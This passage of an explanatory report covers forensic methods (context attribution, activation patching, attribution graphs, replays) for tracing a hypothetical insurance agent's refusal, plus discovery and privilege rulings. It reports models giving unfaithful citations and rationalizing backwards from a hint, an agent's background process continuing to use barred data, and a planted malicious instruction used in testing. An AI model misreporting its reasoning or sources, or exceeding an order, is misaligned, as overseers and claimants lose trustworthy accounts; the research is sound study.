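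If one fire destroys the house before the other arrives, only the first is a cause, however destructive the second would have been. Similarly, the policy reviewer may have taken the figure only from M, leaving S as a backup, or it may have relied on both. The replays would give the same results in either case, because they only show what the system does when one route is closed. To determine which route or routes it used when both were open, the expert needs evidence of how the policy reviewer's model processed its input.

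## Using interpretability to test what influenced each model

The replays showed that M, the other patient's memory item, changed the insurer's decision, but they did not show whether the policy reviewer took the figure of three weeks directly from M or from the retriever's summary, S. To find out, the claimant's expert has to examine the single step in which the reviewer read P, S and M and wrote that the claimant had completed three weeks. Some methods require only that the expert can run the model on altered input. Others require the probabilities that the model assigns to words, and the most detailed require its weights, the billions of numbers adjusted during training.

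### Scoring the recorded answer with passages removed

Context attribution estimates how much each passage in a model's input contributed to its output. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, introduced a method that later studies often use as a point of comparison. The expert doesn't ask the model for a new answer, but calculates how likely the recorded answer would have been with some of the passages missing:

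1. Choose the words to explain, such as "three".
2. Remove a random selection of passages from the input.
3. Calculate the probability that the model would write the same words, given the remaining passages and everything it had already written.
4. Repeat with other random selections.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts the result from which passages were present.

The linear model is:

g(v) = ln[p(v) / (1 − p(v))] ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d·v_d

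Here vᵢ is 1 if passage i is present and 0 if it is missing, p(v) is the probability of the recorded words, and the weight wᵢ is passage i's score. The linear model predicts the log-odds, g(v), because a linear formula can produce values outside the 0 to 1 range of a probability. The fitting procedure, LASSO, also penalizes large weights, which sets most of them to exactly zero. This suits the problem because a statement usually depends on only a few passages.

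The policy reviewer had three passages, which give only eight combinations, so the expert can test them all. In these invented results, P does not affect the word "three", so each row covers two combinations.

| Present, with or without P | Chance of "three" | Log-odds | Linear model's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither M nor S | 2% | −4 | −2.75 |
| M only | 95% | 3 | 1.75 |
| S only | 88% | 2 | 0.75 |
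| M and S | 98% | 4 | 5.25 |

Adding M raises the log-odds by 7 when S is absent and by 2 when S is present, so M's weight is the average, 4.5. Adding S raises them by 6 without M and by 1 with M, so its weight is 3.5. P's weight is 0 and b is −2.75. The LASSO penalty would shrink the weights slightly. Each estimate of the log-odds is off by 1.25 because the formula adds the effects of M and S, but either one alone raises the log-odds nearly as much as both together.

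Testing every combination is impossible for longer inputs. One of Cohen-Wang and colleagues' examples has 98 sentences, which gives more than 10²⁹ combinations, but 32 random ones were enough for a good fit. They tested the method on two small models that answered questions and summarized news. With 32 runs per answer, it matched or beat simpler methods, such as measuring the model's attention to each sentence. When they planted a malicious instruction in the input, the method ranked it as the most influential passage more than 95% of the time. The method may therefore help find a stray item like M, at least when the item has no copy.

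The expert should score the first "three" in the reviewer's output rather than "Recommend refusal". The reviewer wrote "The clinic's records show three" before "Recommend refusal", and the method leaves earlier text in place when it scores later words. If the expert scored "Recommend refusal", the model could get the three weeks from its own earlier sentences, and the method would give M little credit.

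### Using fewer runs

The simplest version of context attribution is leave-one-out, which removes one passage at a time and records the fall in the answer's log-probability:

sᵢ = ln p(answer | all passages) − ln p(answer | all passages except i)

This takes one run per passage, which adds up to a lot of computation for long inputs. *AttriBoT* (2024) reduces the computation partly by having a smaller model discard passages that look unimportant before the real model scores the rest. An investigator could therefore miss a passage that the real model relied on. *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (Pan, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) uses the results so far to choose which passages to remove next, which saves up to 30% of the runs.

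Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, prove that the number of evaluations can depend only on how accurate the scores need to be, without growing with the length of the input. Each evaluation takes more computation than an ordinary run, and the proof assumes that the combined effects of weakening many parts of the input are small enough. They found evidence that this assumption holds for Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model. The method also requires the model's weights because it differentiates through the model.

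### When two passages contain the same fact

Making leave-one-out faster doesn't solve the problem that duplicates caused in the replays. In the example above, removing M lowers the log-probability of "three" by 0.11 and removing S lowers it by 0.03, but removing both lowers it by 4.0.

Tools built on these scores have the same problem. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) describes a method for telling whether information came from the input or from the model's training. The method adds up the positive leave-one-out scores and counts a passage as a source only if its share of the total is at least 1/k, where k is the number of passages. In the insurance example, k is three, M's share is 78% and S's is 22%. Because S's share is less than a third, the method would attribute the content of S to the model's training. That would be wrong, because the training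 can't have included how long this claimant's physiotherapy lasted.

Real documents often repeat facts. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, examined questions about long reports and papers. A necessary fact also appeared outside the passages marked as its source in about a fifth of the questions in their main sample, and in about half of those about financial reports. They then retested four models on questions they had answered correctly with another copy of the fact in the input. Depending on the model, 41% to 56% of the answers stayed correct when only the marked passage was covered up but were no longer correct when every copy was. The test used only 25 to 32 answers per model, on a selected set of questions, but the effect appeared in all four models.

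ContextCite works better than leave-one-out on duplicated passages because some of its random selections leave out both copies, but it still divides the credit between them. In Yuan and colleagues' test, a passage with copies scored about a third as much as a comparable passage without any, although the copies' combined score was about the same as that single passage's.

As in the replays, the expert can remove all the copies together, but has to find them first. Yuan and colleagues built an automatic detector, and removing the copies it found had 78% of the effect of removing all the copies that people or other checks had identified. But the detector found only about 55% of the pages with copies, so someone should check its results. Even then, as Yuan and colleagues point out, no method that deletes passages can show which copy the reviewer used.

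### Citations to sources that the model didn't use

The retriever read both M and the clinic's note N. It may have taken the number from M and attributed it to N because N is the obvious record of this claimant's treatment. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) studied a version of this that is harder to detect, which they call post-rationalization. The cited source supports the statement, but the model got the statement elsewhere. In their experiment, up to 57% of citations were unfaithful in this sense.

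Khan and Bhuyan repeated the experiment with a control in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026). In one example, a model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. The researchers copied four words of that answer into a summary of a Batman cartoon and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the article was still available. Across four sets of questions, planting four words moved between 2.9% and 14.8% of the model's citations. Three versions of the model that developers had further trained to search for correct answers did no better.

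The control matters because an edited passage may attract citations for other reasons. In one variant, the researchers planted the words in a passage that the model had already cited for a different sentence. The model cited it again in 79% to 90% of cases, compared with 100% without the planted words, so the planted words did not raise the rate. Wallat and colleagues reported their rates without such a comparison. The test shows that matching words can attract a citation, but not which source the original answer came from.

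Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) addressed that question more directly in *Cited but Unused*. They picked a number, usually a date, that appeared in both the model's answer and the retrieved passages, changed it throughout the passages, and asked again. If the model repeated the original number, it had answered from what it learned in training. Across six open models, this happened for 1.2% to 15.7% of claims, with the lowest rate in the smallest model. In the four larger models, at least 89% of these claims still had a citation. The rates depend on the size of the change. For one model, the rate rose from 4.6% when the new date was a few years off to 16.3% when it was more than a century off, presumably because the model can reject absurd dates more easily.

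This test needs no special access, and the insurance expert could use it on the policy clause. The reviewer model may well have learned in training that insurers often require six weeks of physiotherapy, though it can't have learned this claimant's treatment history there. If the expert changed "six" to "four" in P, ran the reviewer again and it still wrote "six", its citation of P would be unreliable.

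Abbas and colleagues also tested whether other methods could pick out the claims that came from memory. The scores below, averaged over the six models, give the chance that a method ranks a claim from memory above one from the passages, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Compare the model's prediction with and without the passages, at the disputed number | 0.79 |
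| Make the same comparison over the whole sentence | 0.67 to 0.70 |
| Remove one passage at a time | about 0.61 |
| Check whether a passage supports the claim | 0.51 |

ContextCite itself scored 0.51 on the one model where it was tested. Checking for support did poorly partly because the checker missed contradictions between the edited passages and the claims made from memory, which a careful reader would have noticed. In ordinary use, however, the passages are unedited and the cited source agrees with the claim, so even a perfect check of support would find nothing wrong.

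The best method is also limited because it mainly detects what the model already knew, not whether the model used that knowledge. For 220 of the claims, one model could produce the right number without any passages, but in 191 of those cases it still followed the edited passage. Abbas and colleagues conclude that their detector isn't accurate enough to act on.

### Swapping internal activity between two runs

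An expert with access to a model's weights can examine what the model computes between input and output. At each layer, the model calculates a long list of numbers, called activations, for each word. In activation patching, the expert copies some activations from one run into another to see whether the result changes.

In *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026), van Dort and Heuss used this method to study how Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct decides whether to add a citation:

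1. They asked for the capital of Uganda and supplied a document stating that it is Kampala. The model answered and cited the document. They saved the activations.
2. They asked the same question with an irrelevant document of the same structure. The model answered from memory and didn't cite it.
3. They repeated the second run, but replaced the activations at one place in the model with those saved from the first.
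4. They measured how far this moved the model towards opening a citation bracket instead of ending the sentence.

The score for each place is:

score = (patched − irrelevant) / (relevant − irrelevant)

Each term is the model's preference for the bracket over the full stop. If the preference is 4 with the relevant document, −2 with the irrelevant one and 1 after patching, the score is (1 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.5, so the patch restored half of the difference. The researchers also patched in the other direction to see what would stop the model from citing.

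The word "Uganda" in the question was the most revealing place to swap activations. Swapping them there could restore or break the citation, even though the question was identical in both runs. The activations at that word seemed to mark that a name in the question had also appeared in the document. The activations at the answer were not among the strongest influences on the citation. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that citation may depend on a shortcut that runs alongside the process that produces the answer. If the retriever's model works like this, it could cite a record with the claimant's name on it whether or not the number came from that record.

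The finding comes from one small model answering simple questions in a fixed format, so it may not hold for the insurer's agents. Patching also located parts of the model that matter for citation but did not establish how they connect. No single component could produce a citation alone. Restoring one typically recovered 10% to 30% of the effect, while disrupting one particular component removed more than 60%.

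Patching might not settle the question about M and S either. The expert could record a second run in which M gives eight weeks and copy the activations at M's words into the original run. If the output still contained "three", S's influence might have replaced M's. Barez and colleagues describe evidence of this inside models, where one internal route can compensate when another is blocked. Researchers call this the Hydra effect.

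### Mapping the path from input to output

An attribution graph is an approximate map of how a model produced one particular word. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, build it from a simplified copy of the model. In a language model, attention layers move information from one word to another, and other layers process the information at each word. The neurons in those other layers are hard to interpret, because one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. The researchers therefore train a replacement made of "features", which are inactive most of the time and often correspond to a recognizable idea, such as Texas. The method then has four steps:

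1. Run the original model on the text and record its attention patterns.
2. Run the replacement on the same text with those patterns held fixed, and add error terms wherever its results differ from the original's.
3. Calculate each feature's contribution to every later feature and to the output, by multiplying its activity by the strength of the connection.
4. Remove the features and connections that contribute little.

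Without the error terms, the largest replacement for a small 18-layer model chose the same next word as the original only 50% of the time, in a test that left out easy words. Adding them makes the outputs match exactly, but nobody can interpret an error term, so tracing stops wherever it reaches one. The fourth step typically keeps a tenth of the features and loses about 20% of the behaviour that the full graph explains. The remaining graph can still contain hundreds of features and tens of thousands of connections.

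This is the first method here that could, in principle, show which copy of "three weeks" the policy reviewer used. Deletion tests what the model would have done without M, while the graph estimates how much each copy contributed in the actual run, when both were present. If most of the contribution to "three" came from the words in M, then M was the main source, even if S would have been enough without it. In the two-fires example, this is like finding out which fire reached the house first.

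This use has two important limits. The graph shows that information moved from M to the output, but not why the model attended to M, because the method takes the attention patterns as given. The full graph can also have millions of connections even for a short text, and the reviewer's input might run to many pages.

The simplified copy may also work differently from the original model, so the graph gives only a hypothesis to test on the original. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph suggested that the model first identified Texas and then Austin. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". Such a result is much stronger evidence of how the model reached its answer than the graph alone.

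### Two explanations that didn't match

Two of Lindsey and colleagues' findings bear on whether a court should believe a model's explanation of its own reasoning. In the first, which Barez and colleagues summarize, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. The graph showed features that do addition and others that work like a lookup table, such as one for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, its reply described adding the digits and carrying the one, but didn't mention the lookup.

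In the second, the researchers gave the model a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote out a multi-step calculation that ended in 4. According to the graph, the model had worked backwards from the hint, choosing an intermediate value of 0.8 because it would lead to 4. A reader of *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's post about the research, compared this with how the model writes rhyming verse by choosing the last word of a line and then composing the line to reach it.

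The second finding is more troubling for an insurer. Leaving out part of the method for adding two numbers doesn't make the sum wrong, but a model that works backwards can justify whatever it was told. If another agent's message had already recommended refusal, the policy reviewer might have looked for a figure below six to support it, and its report would look the same as one that started from the evidence.

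Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that these examples are selective. Their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the texts they tried, and even in those cases captured only a small part of what the model was doing. Claude 3.5 Haiku dates from October 2024, and much more capable models have since replaced it.

### Putting activations into words

Graphs take experts a long time to read, so some researchers use a language model to describe activations in ordinary language, a method called activation verbalization. The expert could apply it to the policy reviewer's activations at the word "three". A description like "a figure from another patient's record" would be far easier to use than a diagram of several hundred features.

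But the answer is also text from a language model, and it could be fluent but wrong, just like the reviewer's own reasoning. Barez and colleagues count verbalization among the efficient methods that provide only coarse or correlational analysis. Activations can contain information that the model never used, so a correct description of them might still not explain why the model wrote "three". Before relying on such a description, the expert would need an error rate for this kind of question. The expert could estimate one using the planted memory items suggested earlier for testing written reasoning, by counting how often the descriptions identified the items that changed the outcome.

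### From one model to four agents

The main obstacle in the insurance case is that the insurer rents its models, so neither the insurer nor the claimant's expert has the access needed to patch activations or build an attribution graph. The provider could run these tests, as Anthropic did with its own model, but the claimant would then depend on the provider's cooperation and its account of the results.

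Context attribution needs less access to the model, but it may also be unavailable. Pan and colleagues' method works with any rented model whose provider returns word probabilities. Abbas and colleagues report that closed frontier models don't expose the probabilities their method needs. Without them, the expert can rerun the policy reviewer many times with different passages and count how often it writes "three". This gives similar information but costs more.

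An insurer that runs open models is in a better position. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software for building attribution graphs on popular models with published weights. *Circuit-Tracer* (2025), which describes the library, reports tests on models of up to 14 billion parameters. The studies of citations by Abbas and colleagues, Khan and Bhuyan, and van Dort and Heuss also used models no larger than about that size. None of this work covers a claims system built on a much larger model. Testing a small open model in place of a rented one would mostly provide evidence about the small model.

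Each attribution graph also explains only one word in one output, and the figure of three weeks passed through at least three outputs: the retriever's summary, the policy reviewer's report and the letter. If each graph independently had a one in four chance of being informative, all three would be informative in only one case in 64. The real odds could be better, since copying a number may be easier to trace than most of what models do. If the agents use different models, each model also needs its own trained replacement model. Zhu and colleagues write that researchers developed most interpretability methods for static models, not for systems that plan, act and adapt over many steps.

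The analyses still have to be joined. Agents exchange text, not activations, so each message is a natural place to stop one analysis and start the next. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) links analyses in this way for conversations between a user, a model and its tools. Its method finds the earlier messages that contributed most to a statement, then repeats the search for each of those messages until it reaches something that the user or the system's operator supplied. When it reaches a tool's result, it continues from the message that called the tool.

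In one example, an airline's agent told a customer that travel insurance would cover a full refund. Ordinary attribution pointed to the previous message, which confirmed the cancellation but contained nothing about insurance. The repeated search found that the claim depended on the customer's statement about a health problem. Across four open models, ordinary attribution found 11% to 38% of the original sources, and the repeated search found 82% to 94%.

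For the insurer, this would mean tracing "three" from the letter to the policy reviewer's report, from there to S and M, and from S back to M. The method also works on conversations produced by closed models, because an open model can read the transcript instead, but the attention patterns then come from the open model and not from the model that wrote the messages. The benchmark has a similar limit, because language models produced most of its reference answers by judging which messages each statement drew on, with people checking a sample and settling disagreements. A high score therefore shows that the method can reconstruct where information in a transcript probably came from, but not that removing a source would have changed the agent's decision.

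The scores from separate steps don't combine into a single number, either. Tang and colleagues note that scores vary between parts of a conversation and between attribution methods, so their software compares them only within a step. If M scored 0.12 in the retriever's step and S scored 0.08 in the policy reviewer's, multiplying the two wouldn't give M's share of the refusal. Researchers have no agreed method for calculating that share from internal analyses of several models.

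### What a partial test can refute

An incomplete analysis can prove an explanation wrong. Lindsey and colleagues call their examples "existence proofs", meaning that each shows a mechanism operated in a particular case, whatever else was going on. To show that Claude's account of how it added 36 and 59 left something out, they needed to find only one mechanism missing from it, not explain everything the model did.

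Suppose the insurer runs open models and argues that the policy reviewer took its figure only from the retriever's summary, S, so the retriever's supplier should pay. The expert finds that features at M's words contributed strongly to "three". Suppressing those features in the real model sharply lowers the probability of "three", although S is still in the input. This result refutes the claim that the reviewer used only S, even if large parts of the graph remain unexplained.

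If the expert found no contribution from M, that would prove much less than finding one, because the contribution could be hidden in the error terms, the attention patterns or the parts that the software removed. The same applies to the earlier example of an insurer that refuses a claim because of what an address suggests about ethnicity. If suppressing features related to ethnicity turned the refusal into an approval, the stated reason about physiotherapy would be incomplete at best. But the insurer couldn't use an unchanged refusal as proof that its agents had ignored ethnicity.

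As with the replays, the expert should fix the test in advance, because there are thousands of features to choose from. Lindsey and colleagues chose and labelled their groups of features before measuring the effects of disturbing them. The expert should also suppress unrelated features by the same amount and check whether the answer is still "three", since any strong enough disturbance might change it.

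For most claimants, an internal test wouldn't be worth the cost. A lawyer who wants to show that the letter's stated source is wrong can compare the letter with N, and the replays already show that M changed the outcome. An internal test becomes useful when it matters how M changed the outcome, as it would if the insurer's two suppliers blamed each other. Even then, finding that the reviewer took "three" from M wouldn't show that the word led to the refusal. Showing that would still require running the claim again.

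## Presenting and challenging the links in a proceeding

The claimant's expert has compared the refusal letter with the clinic's note N, used the log to find that M reached the agents, and shown through replays that the system refuses far less often without M. A judge can't do much with a long log and 80 saved runs, so the expert has to turn them into a file that a lay reader can follow and that the insurer's expert can check and challenge.

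### Explanations generated from the log

Software can write a first draft of an explanation. The method of Vineis and colleagues, which looks for steps in a trace that lack evidence, also produces explanations. For each requirement of the task, a language model proposes whether the agent treated it as settled and on what evidence, with pointers to the exact log entries. A program with fixed rules discards any proposal whose pointers are invalid. The model then turns the finished report into prose, using only the report's contents.

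The report separates evidence that came from the agent itself, such as its notes, from evidence its tools returned. It also flags evidence the agent had but didn't act on.

The researchers tested the method on 548 runs in which agents answered questions using tools such as web search. For 32 of the runs, a person also built a reference report by hand. Under a strict marking scheme, the method filled in 82% of the entries correctly on average, compared with 6% for a language model that filled in the same form in one go. Human evaluators gave a good overall rating to 97% of the method's narratives, but to only 31% of those that a model wrote directly from the log. They judged most of these direct narratives reasonably complete, but 46% of them unfaithful to the log.

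The advantage is large, but the human evaluation covered only 12 questions, and none of the tasks was a decision about a person. Nearly one entry in five was still wrong or missing, so somebody has to check each one against the log before it goes into evidence. A language model can't do this check yet, since the one the researchers used as a judge caught only 11 of the 33 narratives that people had rated poor overall.

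The wording of a requirement can also affect how the report assesses it. If the requirement is "establish how many weeks of physiotherapy the claimant completed", N is in the trace and answers it, so the report could mark it as settled with good evidence even though the agents used a different number. If the requirement were "show that the claimant completed fewer than six weeks", N would contradict it, but the retriever's summary S might still count as evidence if the software treated a message from another agent as a tool's result.

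Vineis and colleagues call their explanations faithful, meaning faithful to the log and not to what happened inside the model. They also cite a warning by Ehsan and colleagues that showing people a chain of thought can create an "illusion of explainability". A reader who follows each sentence of the policy reviewer's reasoning may feel they know why the insurer refused, even though the text never mentions M. A well-written narrative generated from the log could have the same effect.

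### The expert's file

The file should therefore begin with a short statement that a person has written and checked:

The letter states that the claimant completed three weeks of physiotherapy and cites the clinic's note, but the note records eight. The insurer's system had also read another patient's record, which lists three weeks. In tests, the system refused the claim 18 out of 20 times with that record and 4 out of 20 without it.

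The links that the expert's conclusion depends on come next, each with its evidence. The results in this example are invented, like the rest of the case.

| Link | Evidence | How the insurer could attack it |
|---|---|---|
| The letter came from the logged run | The log contains the letter's full text | Show that an employee rewrote the letter afterwards |
| M reached the agents in that run | Entries that the software wrote at the time | Show that the software mislabelled the item |
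| The saved copy of M is the version they read | Its hash matches the one in the log | Show that M changed between two steps |
| The replay reproduced the original system | Same model version, instructions, settings and saved tool results | Find a difference, such as an update by the model's provider |
| M's three-week figure caused the fall in refusals | Changing "three" to "eight" in M had about the same effect as removing M | Repeat the runs, or get a similar fall from an irrelevant edit |

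The appendices should contain the log extracts, the replay code, the output of every run, and any written reasoning, labelled as the agent's own account.

The file also needs a list that matches each document's name in the agents' messages to the actual document. *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (Yun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes 64 cases, including one in which an agent read a bill, sent money to the account number on it, and cited its source as "in-3". The log showed that the bill contained the number, but only a separate table showed that "in-3" meant the bill. The researchers asked two language models to reconstruct such links, sometimes without the table. In 28 cases the answer depended on the missing table, so the models should have said the evidence was insufficient. Claude Sonnet still named a source in 26 of them, and was right in 22 of those.

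An expert who used Sonnet would have looked very accurate while presenting guesses as findings. A second reader's agreement doesn't help, because both may be making the same sensible guess. Both models did better when given the table, so a company should preserve it with the log.

### The methods against the reliability factors

If the expert testifies, the judge will probably consider each method separately under the *Daubert* factors. The newest results on log integrity come from *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026), which describes a system that seals agent runs and can replay them. The system detected all three kinds of tampering tested. But across ten scenarios, its records contained on average only 65% of the kinds of evidence each scenario should have produced.

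| Method | Tested? | Error rates found in research | Standards | Accepted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log integrity | Yes | Hash chains missed all 28 records that were false from the start. Comparison with a second record exposed 64 of 66 alterations, with no false alarms on 84 clean records | An internet standard for timestamps; an international logging standard in final draft | Hashes and signatures are; they don't prove that a log is complete |
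| Citation checks | Yes, in medicine and web research | One automated judge agreed with the consensus of three doctors 88% of the time. Another, with a harder task, agreed with people 76% of the time | Common definitions of recall and precision, but different rules for splitting a text into claims | Reading a source against a claim is ordinary legal work; automated judging is less settled |
| Reasoning tests | Yes, mostly on maths and multiple-choice questions | One detector missed 0.7% of the runs that used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the others. In a study of code analysis, AI judges caught only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses | Public test data, but competing definitions of faithfulness | Disputed |
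| Replay | Yes, mostly on parts of systems | The expert can calculate the sampling error from the number of runs. As a way to find the faulty step in a failed run, one method was right 33.3% of the time | The expert has to write a protocol for the case | Controlled comparison is normal science; its use on agents is new |
| Internal methods | Yes, mostly on small or older models | The best detector of claims made from memory scored 0.79, where 0.5 is chance. Attribution graphs gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of texts | Public software, but no agreed way to combine results from several models | Still a research field |

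Most of these figures come from tasks unlike an insurance claim, so an expert shouldn't present them as the error rate for this case. They also go out of date. *Reliability and Admissibility of AI-Generated Forensic Evidence in Criminal Trials* (2026) notes that changes in a model can alter its error rate, and that suppliers' trade secrets can limit peer review.

Replay is arguably the most reliable way to show causation, because the expert can measure its random error on the disputed claim itself. The insurer would do better to challenge how closely the replay matched the original system, since repeating the replay doesn't correct a mismatch.

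### Obtaining the record

In a US federal lawsuit, a party can demand relevant, non-privileged material if the request is proportionate to the case. Arnold & Porter's *Courts are starting to define what AI discovery means* (2025) lists what this might include for AI tools: prompts, outputs, AI-generated summaries, and some records of the model, its settings and who had access to it. The claimant should ask for the whole log of the claim, everything else a replay needs, and the table of document names.

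The claimant should also ask how the insurer configured its logging. A model essay in ComplexDiscovery's *When the agent becomes a witness*, a tutorial for lawyers, explains why this matters. Engineers might reasonably record only one request in a hundred, but that makes the log nearly useless as evidence. A company might also record who approved a decision but not how long the approver had it on screen, a detail that could suggest whether they read it.

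Courts have ordered companies to hand over very large numbers of AI logs. According to K&L Gates' *Is AI Generated Content Discoverable* (2026), a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI in December 2025 to produce millions of anonymized logs in a copyright case. Bot Mutiny's *Udio Must Give Sony a Sample of Its Prompt Logs* (2026) reports that in Sony's lawsuit against the music generator Udio, the parties hired a neutral statistician to help choose a representative sample of prompts and outputs. The judge ordered Udio to produce the sample by 18 December 2026. If many policyholders sued the insurer together, a similar sample could show how often its letters contain facts from someone else's claim.

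Getting permission to test a system is harder. In *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, the plaintiffs wanted measurements of how well an AI tool had selected documents for the lawsuit from a set of 204,444. ComplexDiscovery reports that the magistrate judge refused because the plaintiffs hadn't shown that anything was missing. The claimant is in a stronger position, since the letter contradicts its own source. The insurer's agents also made the disputed decision, whereas LinkedIn's tool only helped its lawyers search for evidence.

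Some of the record may be on the model provider's computers. In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, a federal appeals court concluded in August 2026 that when a user sends an AI agent to shop on Amazon, the user is probably accessing Amazon's systems, rather than the company that operates the agent. ComplexDiscovery notes that the operator may therefore hold prompts and action records without being a party to a later lawsuit. The claimant could subpoena the insurer's model provider, but the Stored Communications Act restricts what such companies can disclose. It would usually be easier to have the insurer, as the account holder, request its own data.

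M also belongs to another patient's file. The judge could order an anonymized copy, as in the OpenAI copyright case. But judges don't always keep such records confidential. In December 2026, one ordered the release of ChatGPT conversations linked to a school shooting, with most redactions removed, after rejecting OpenAI's attempt to keep them confidential, according to The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026). The patient in M has no connection with the dispute, so the case for hiding their identity is much stronger than the case for keeping those conversations confidential.

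### Privilege and the expert's own prompts

US law protects confidential communications with a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice, and material that a party prepares because it expects a lawsuit. The insurer's original log should get neither protection, because the software wrote it in the ordinary course of handling a claim. But a replay that the insurer's lawyers order after the claimant complains may be protected. They could have a consultant run it privately and, if the result hurts the insurer's case, not call that consultant as a witness. The claimant therefore needs an independent replay and shouldn't assume that the insurer will volunteer its own.

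Courts haven't settled how privilege applies to people's conversations with AI. ComplexDiscovery describes two 2026 rulings, issued a week apart, that reached opposite results. In *United States v. Heppner*, a court refused to protect documents that a criminal defendant had made with a chatbot on his own initiative. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, another court protected the AI materials of a plaintiff who was representing herself.

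Experts can keep less secret. In *Conservation Law Foundation v. Equilon*, a pollution case over a fuel terminal in Connecticut, the foundation's expert, the historian Naomi Oreskes, testified that she had used AI "as a sieve" to find relevant documents. In May 2026, a magistrate judge ordered the foundation to disclose the prompts she or her team had used. A district judge upheld the order in November. According to Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026), the district judge held that the basis for an expert's opinions, which her report has to disclose, includes the prompts used to choose which documents she reviews.

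The Initial Report (2026) notes that her assistant had not kept a complete log of the prompts and outputs. If the foundation finds nothing more after a diligent search, it must say so in a signed response, and the court can impose sanctions if that is untrue, according to eDiscovery Today's *Prompts Generated by an Expert Are Discoverable* (2026). Mayer Brown (2026) argues that such orders could be a heavy burden when experts work with AI interactively, and that existing case law doesn't clearly separate real methodology from discarded preliminary research.

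If the claimant's expert uses a language model to search the log, they should save every prompt and answer from the first day. Concern about this requirement is fair, but an expert who criticizes an insurer's records has little basis for objecting to keeping their own.

### When part of the record is gone

Suppose the insurer's routine clean-up deletes M after the claimant appeals. Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies if a party fails to take reasonable steps to preserve electronic information that it should have kept, and the lost information cannot be replaced. The judge can order measures to cure the harm, such as letting the claimant present evidence about the loss. The party must have intended to deprive the other side of the information before the judge can tell the jury to presume that it was unfavourable to that party. A careless deletion of M would therefore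 probably not win the case for the claimant.

The duty to preserve also has limits. In May 2025, the court in the copyright litigation ordered OpenAI to keep all its output logs from then on. Arnold & Porter reports that this broad requirement later ended, and that preservation has to be targeted. In July 2026, the *New York Times* and other news organizations asked the judge to sanction OpenAI for allegedly deleting conversation logs, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*.

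The claimant's lawyer should write to the insurer as early as possible, naming the claim, the date, the memory store and the model version, because the insurer will find it much harder to excuse losing something it was asked for by name.

### Rulings on what agents did

Two rulings from 2026 directly concern the actions of AI agents. In *Airbnb v. Tillman*, a trademark case in Kansas, Alan Tillman represented himself. A protective order required each side to certify certain safeguards in writing before submitting the other's confidential files to an AI tool. One safeguard was the ability to delete the files from the tool. Tillman gave an agent, OpenAI's Codex, access to a folder on his computer that contained Airbnb's files. He argued that he hadn't uploaded anything.

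On 2 December 2026, a magistrate judge ruled that giving the agent access counted as submission. Robinson (2026) reports in *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission* that she barred Tillman from using AI on Airbnb's confidential material and ordered him to pay Airbnb's expenses for the sanctions motion. She refused to ban AI from the case altogether. The ruling concerned what the agent could access, so the judge didn't have to decide why the agent produced any particular output.

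The other case, *Capconvert v. Brown*, involved a man accused of taking trade secrets from his former employer. A court order barred him from using AI agents built with the employer's information. He told his agent to stop, but a background process kept using the data. Faegre Drinker's *Defendants' AI Agent's Actions Expose Them to Sanctions* (2026) reports that the judge found a violation of the order and wrote that the man's attempt to separate his own actions from the agent's "rings hollow". If a court ordered the insurer to stop using other patients' files, the insurer would have to make sure that its agents had stopped.

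No 2025 or 2026 ruling found for this report decides whether an agent's trace can prove why the agent made a decision. At the end of August 2026, ComplexDiscovery was still waiting for the first order that directly addresses whether an agent log is authentic. Both sides in the insurance case would have to argue from the general rules and cases about other kinds of software.

### Repeating the replay

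The insurer's expert has to be able to repeat the claimant's replays. "Replay" can also mean playing back the model's saved responses without calling the model again, as one mode of Seyedkazemi Ardebili's system does. Playback can confirm what the record contains, but not what a system would have done without M, which requires new responses from a working model. Even in playback, only 2 of 10 workloads that used tools ran to completion, because the system didn't supply the tools' saved results.

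A rerun with a working model may also fail to reproduce the disputed event. Yun and colleagues reran a task in which an agent had taken a harmful action, twice with the suspected source and twice without it. The action didn't occur in any of the four runs, so they learned nothing about the source. The insurer's system refuses the claim in 90% of unchanged runs, so the refusal is easy to study. If the system refused in only 2% of runs, the expert would need hundreds of runs to see any effect.

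The expert should agree on the test plan with the insurer's expert beforehand. If the insurer won't hand over its system, its engineers could run the tests while both experts watch.

A protective order like the one in *Airbnb* could restrict a replay on a rented model, because the replay sends the insurer's confidential files to an AI tool. The expert might have to promise that the provider will delete them. Tillman said he couldn't certify how his provider's retention and backup systems worked, and most experts would have the same difficulty. The order should therefore explicitly permit the replay and specify what the expert has to certify.

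In criminal cases, a prosecutor who wants to use a replay report should also expect to call someone who worked on it. According to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, the Supreme Court held in *Smith v. Arizona* that prosecutors can't introduce a forensic report, if it counts as testimony, through an expert who took no part in making it.

### What the expert can say

Each result supports a fairly narrow statement, and under cross-examination it is easy to slip into a broader one.

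| The expert could say | The expert could not say | Why not |
|---|---|---|
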